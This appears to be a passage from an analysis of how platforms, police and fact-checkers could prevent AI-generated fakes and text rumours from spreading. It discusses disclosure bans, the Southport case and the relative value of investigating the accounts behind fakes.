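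A platform could deal with many fakes at once by refusing to pay the accounts that make them. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues propose a permanent ban for creators who fail to disclose AI-generated content three times, and want platforms to develop ways of spotting copycat campaigns. Such methods could catch many of the fakes in their study, which used almost the same template to show Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announcing invented fines or restrictions.

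Prevention also has drawbacks. A ban for undisclosed AI use would also penalize people whose fakes do no harm, and most of the AI items in the study had little potential for harm. Limits on forwarding slow true messages along with false ones. Platforms may also refuse to act when the material brings them views.

For some text rumors, the most useful step is to publish the facts before a false version spreads. In August 2025, after a false name for the Southport suspect had spread, British police adopted guidance that encourages forces to consider releasing a suspect's nationality and ethnicity in high-profile cases. Releasing those details could have weakened the Southport rumor without a fact-check, although officers must also avoid prejudicing a trial.

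Fact-checkers can help with prevention by tracing who is behind a group of fakes. Suppose an investigation takes 200 hours and leads TikTok to remove accounts that would have received another 20 million views. With the same harm per view as before, the investigation scores 100,000, more than six times as much as checking one of the accounts' videos. If TikTok ignores the findings, the score is close to zero.
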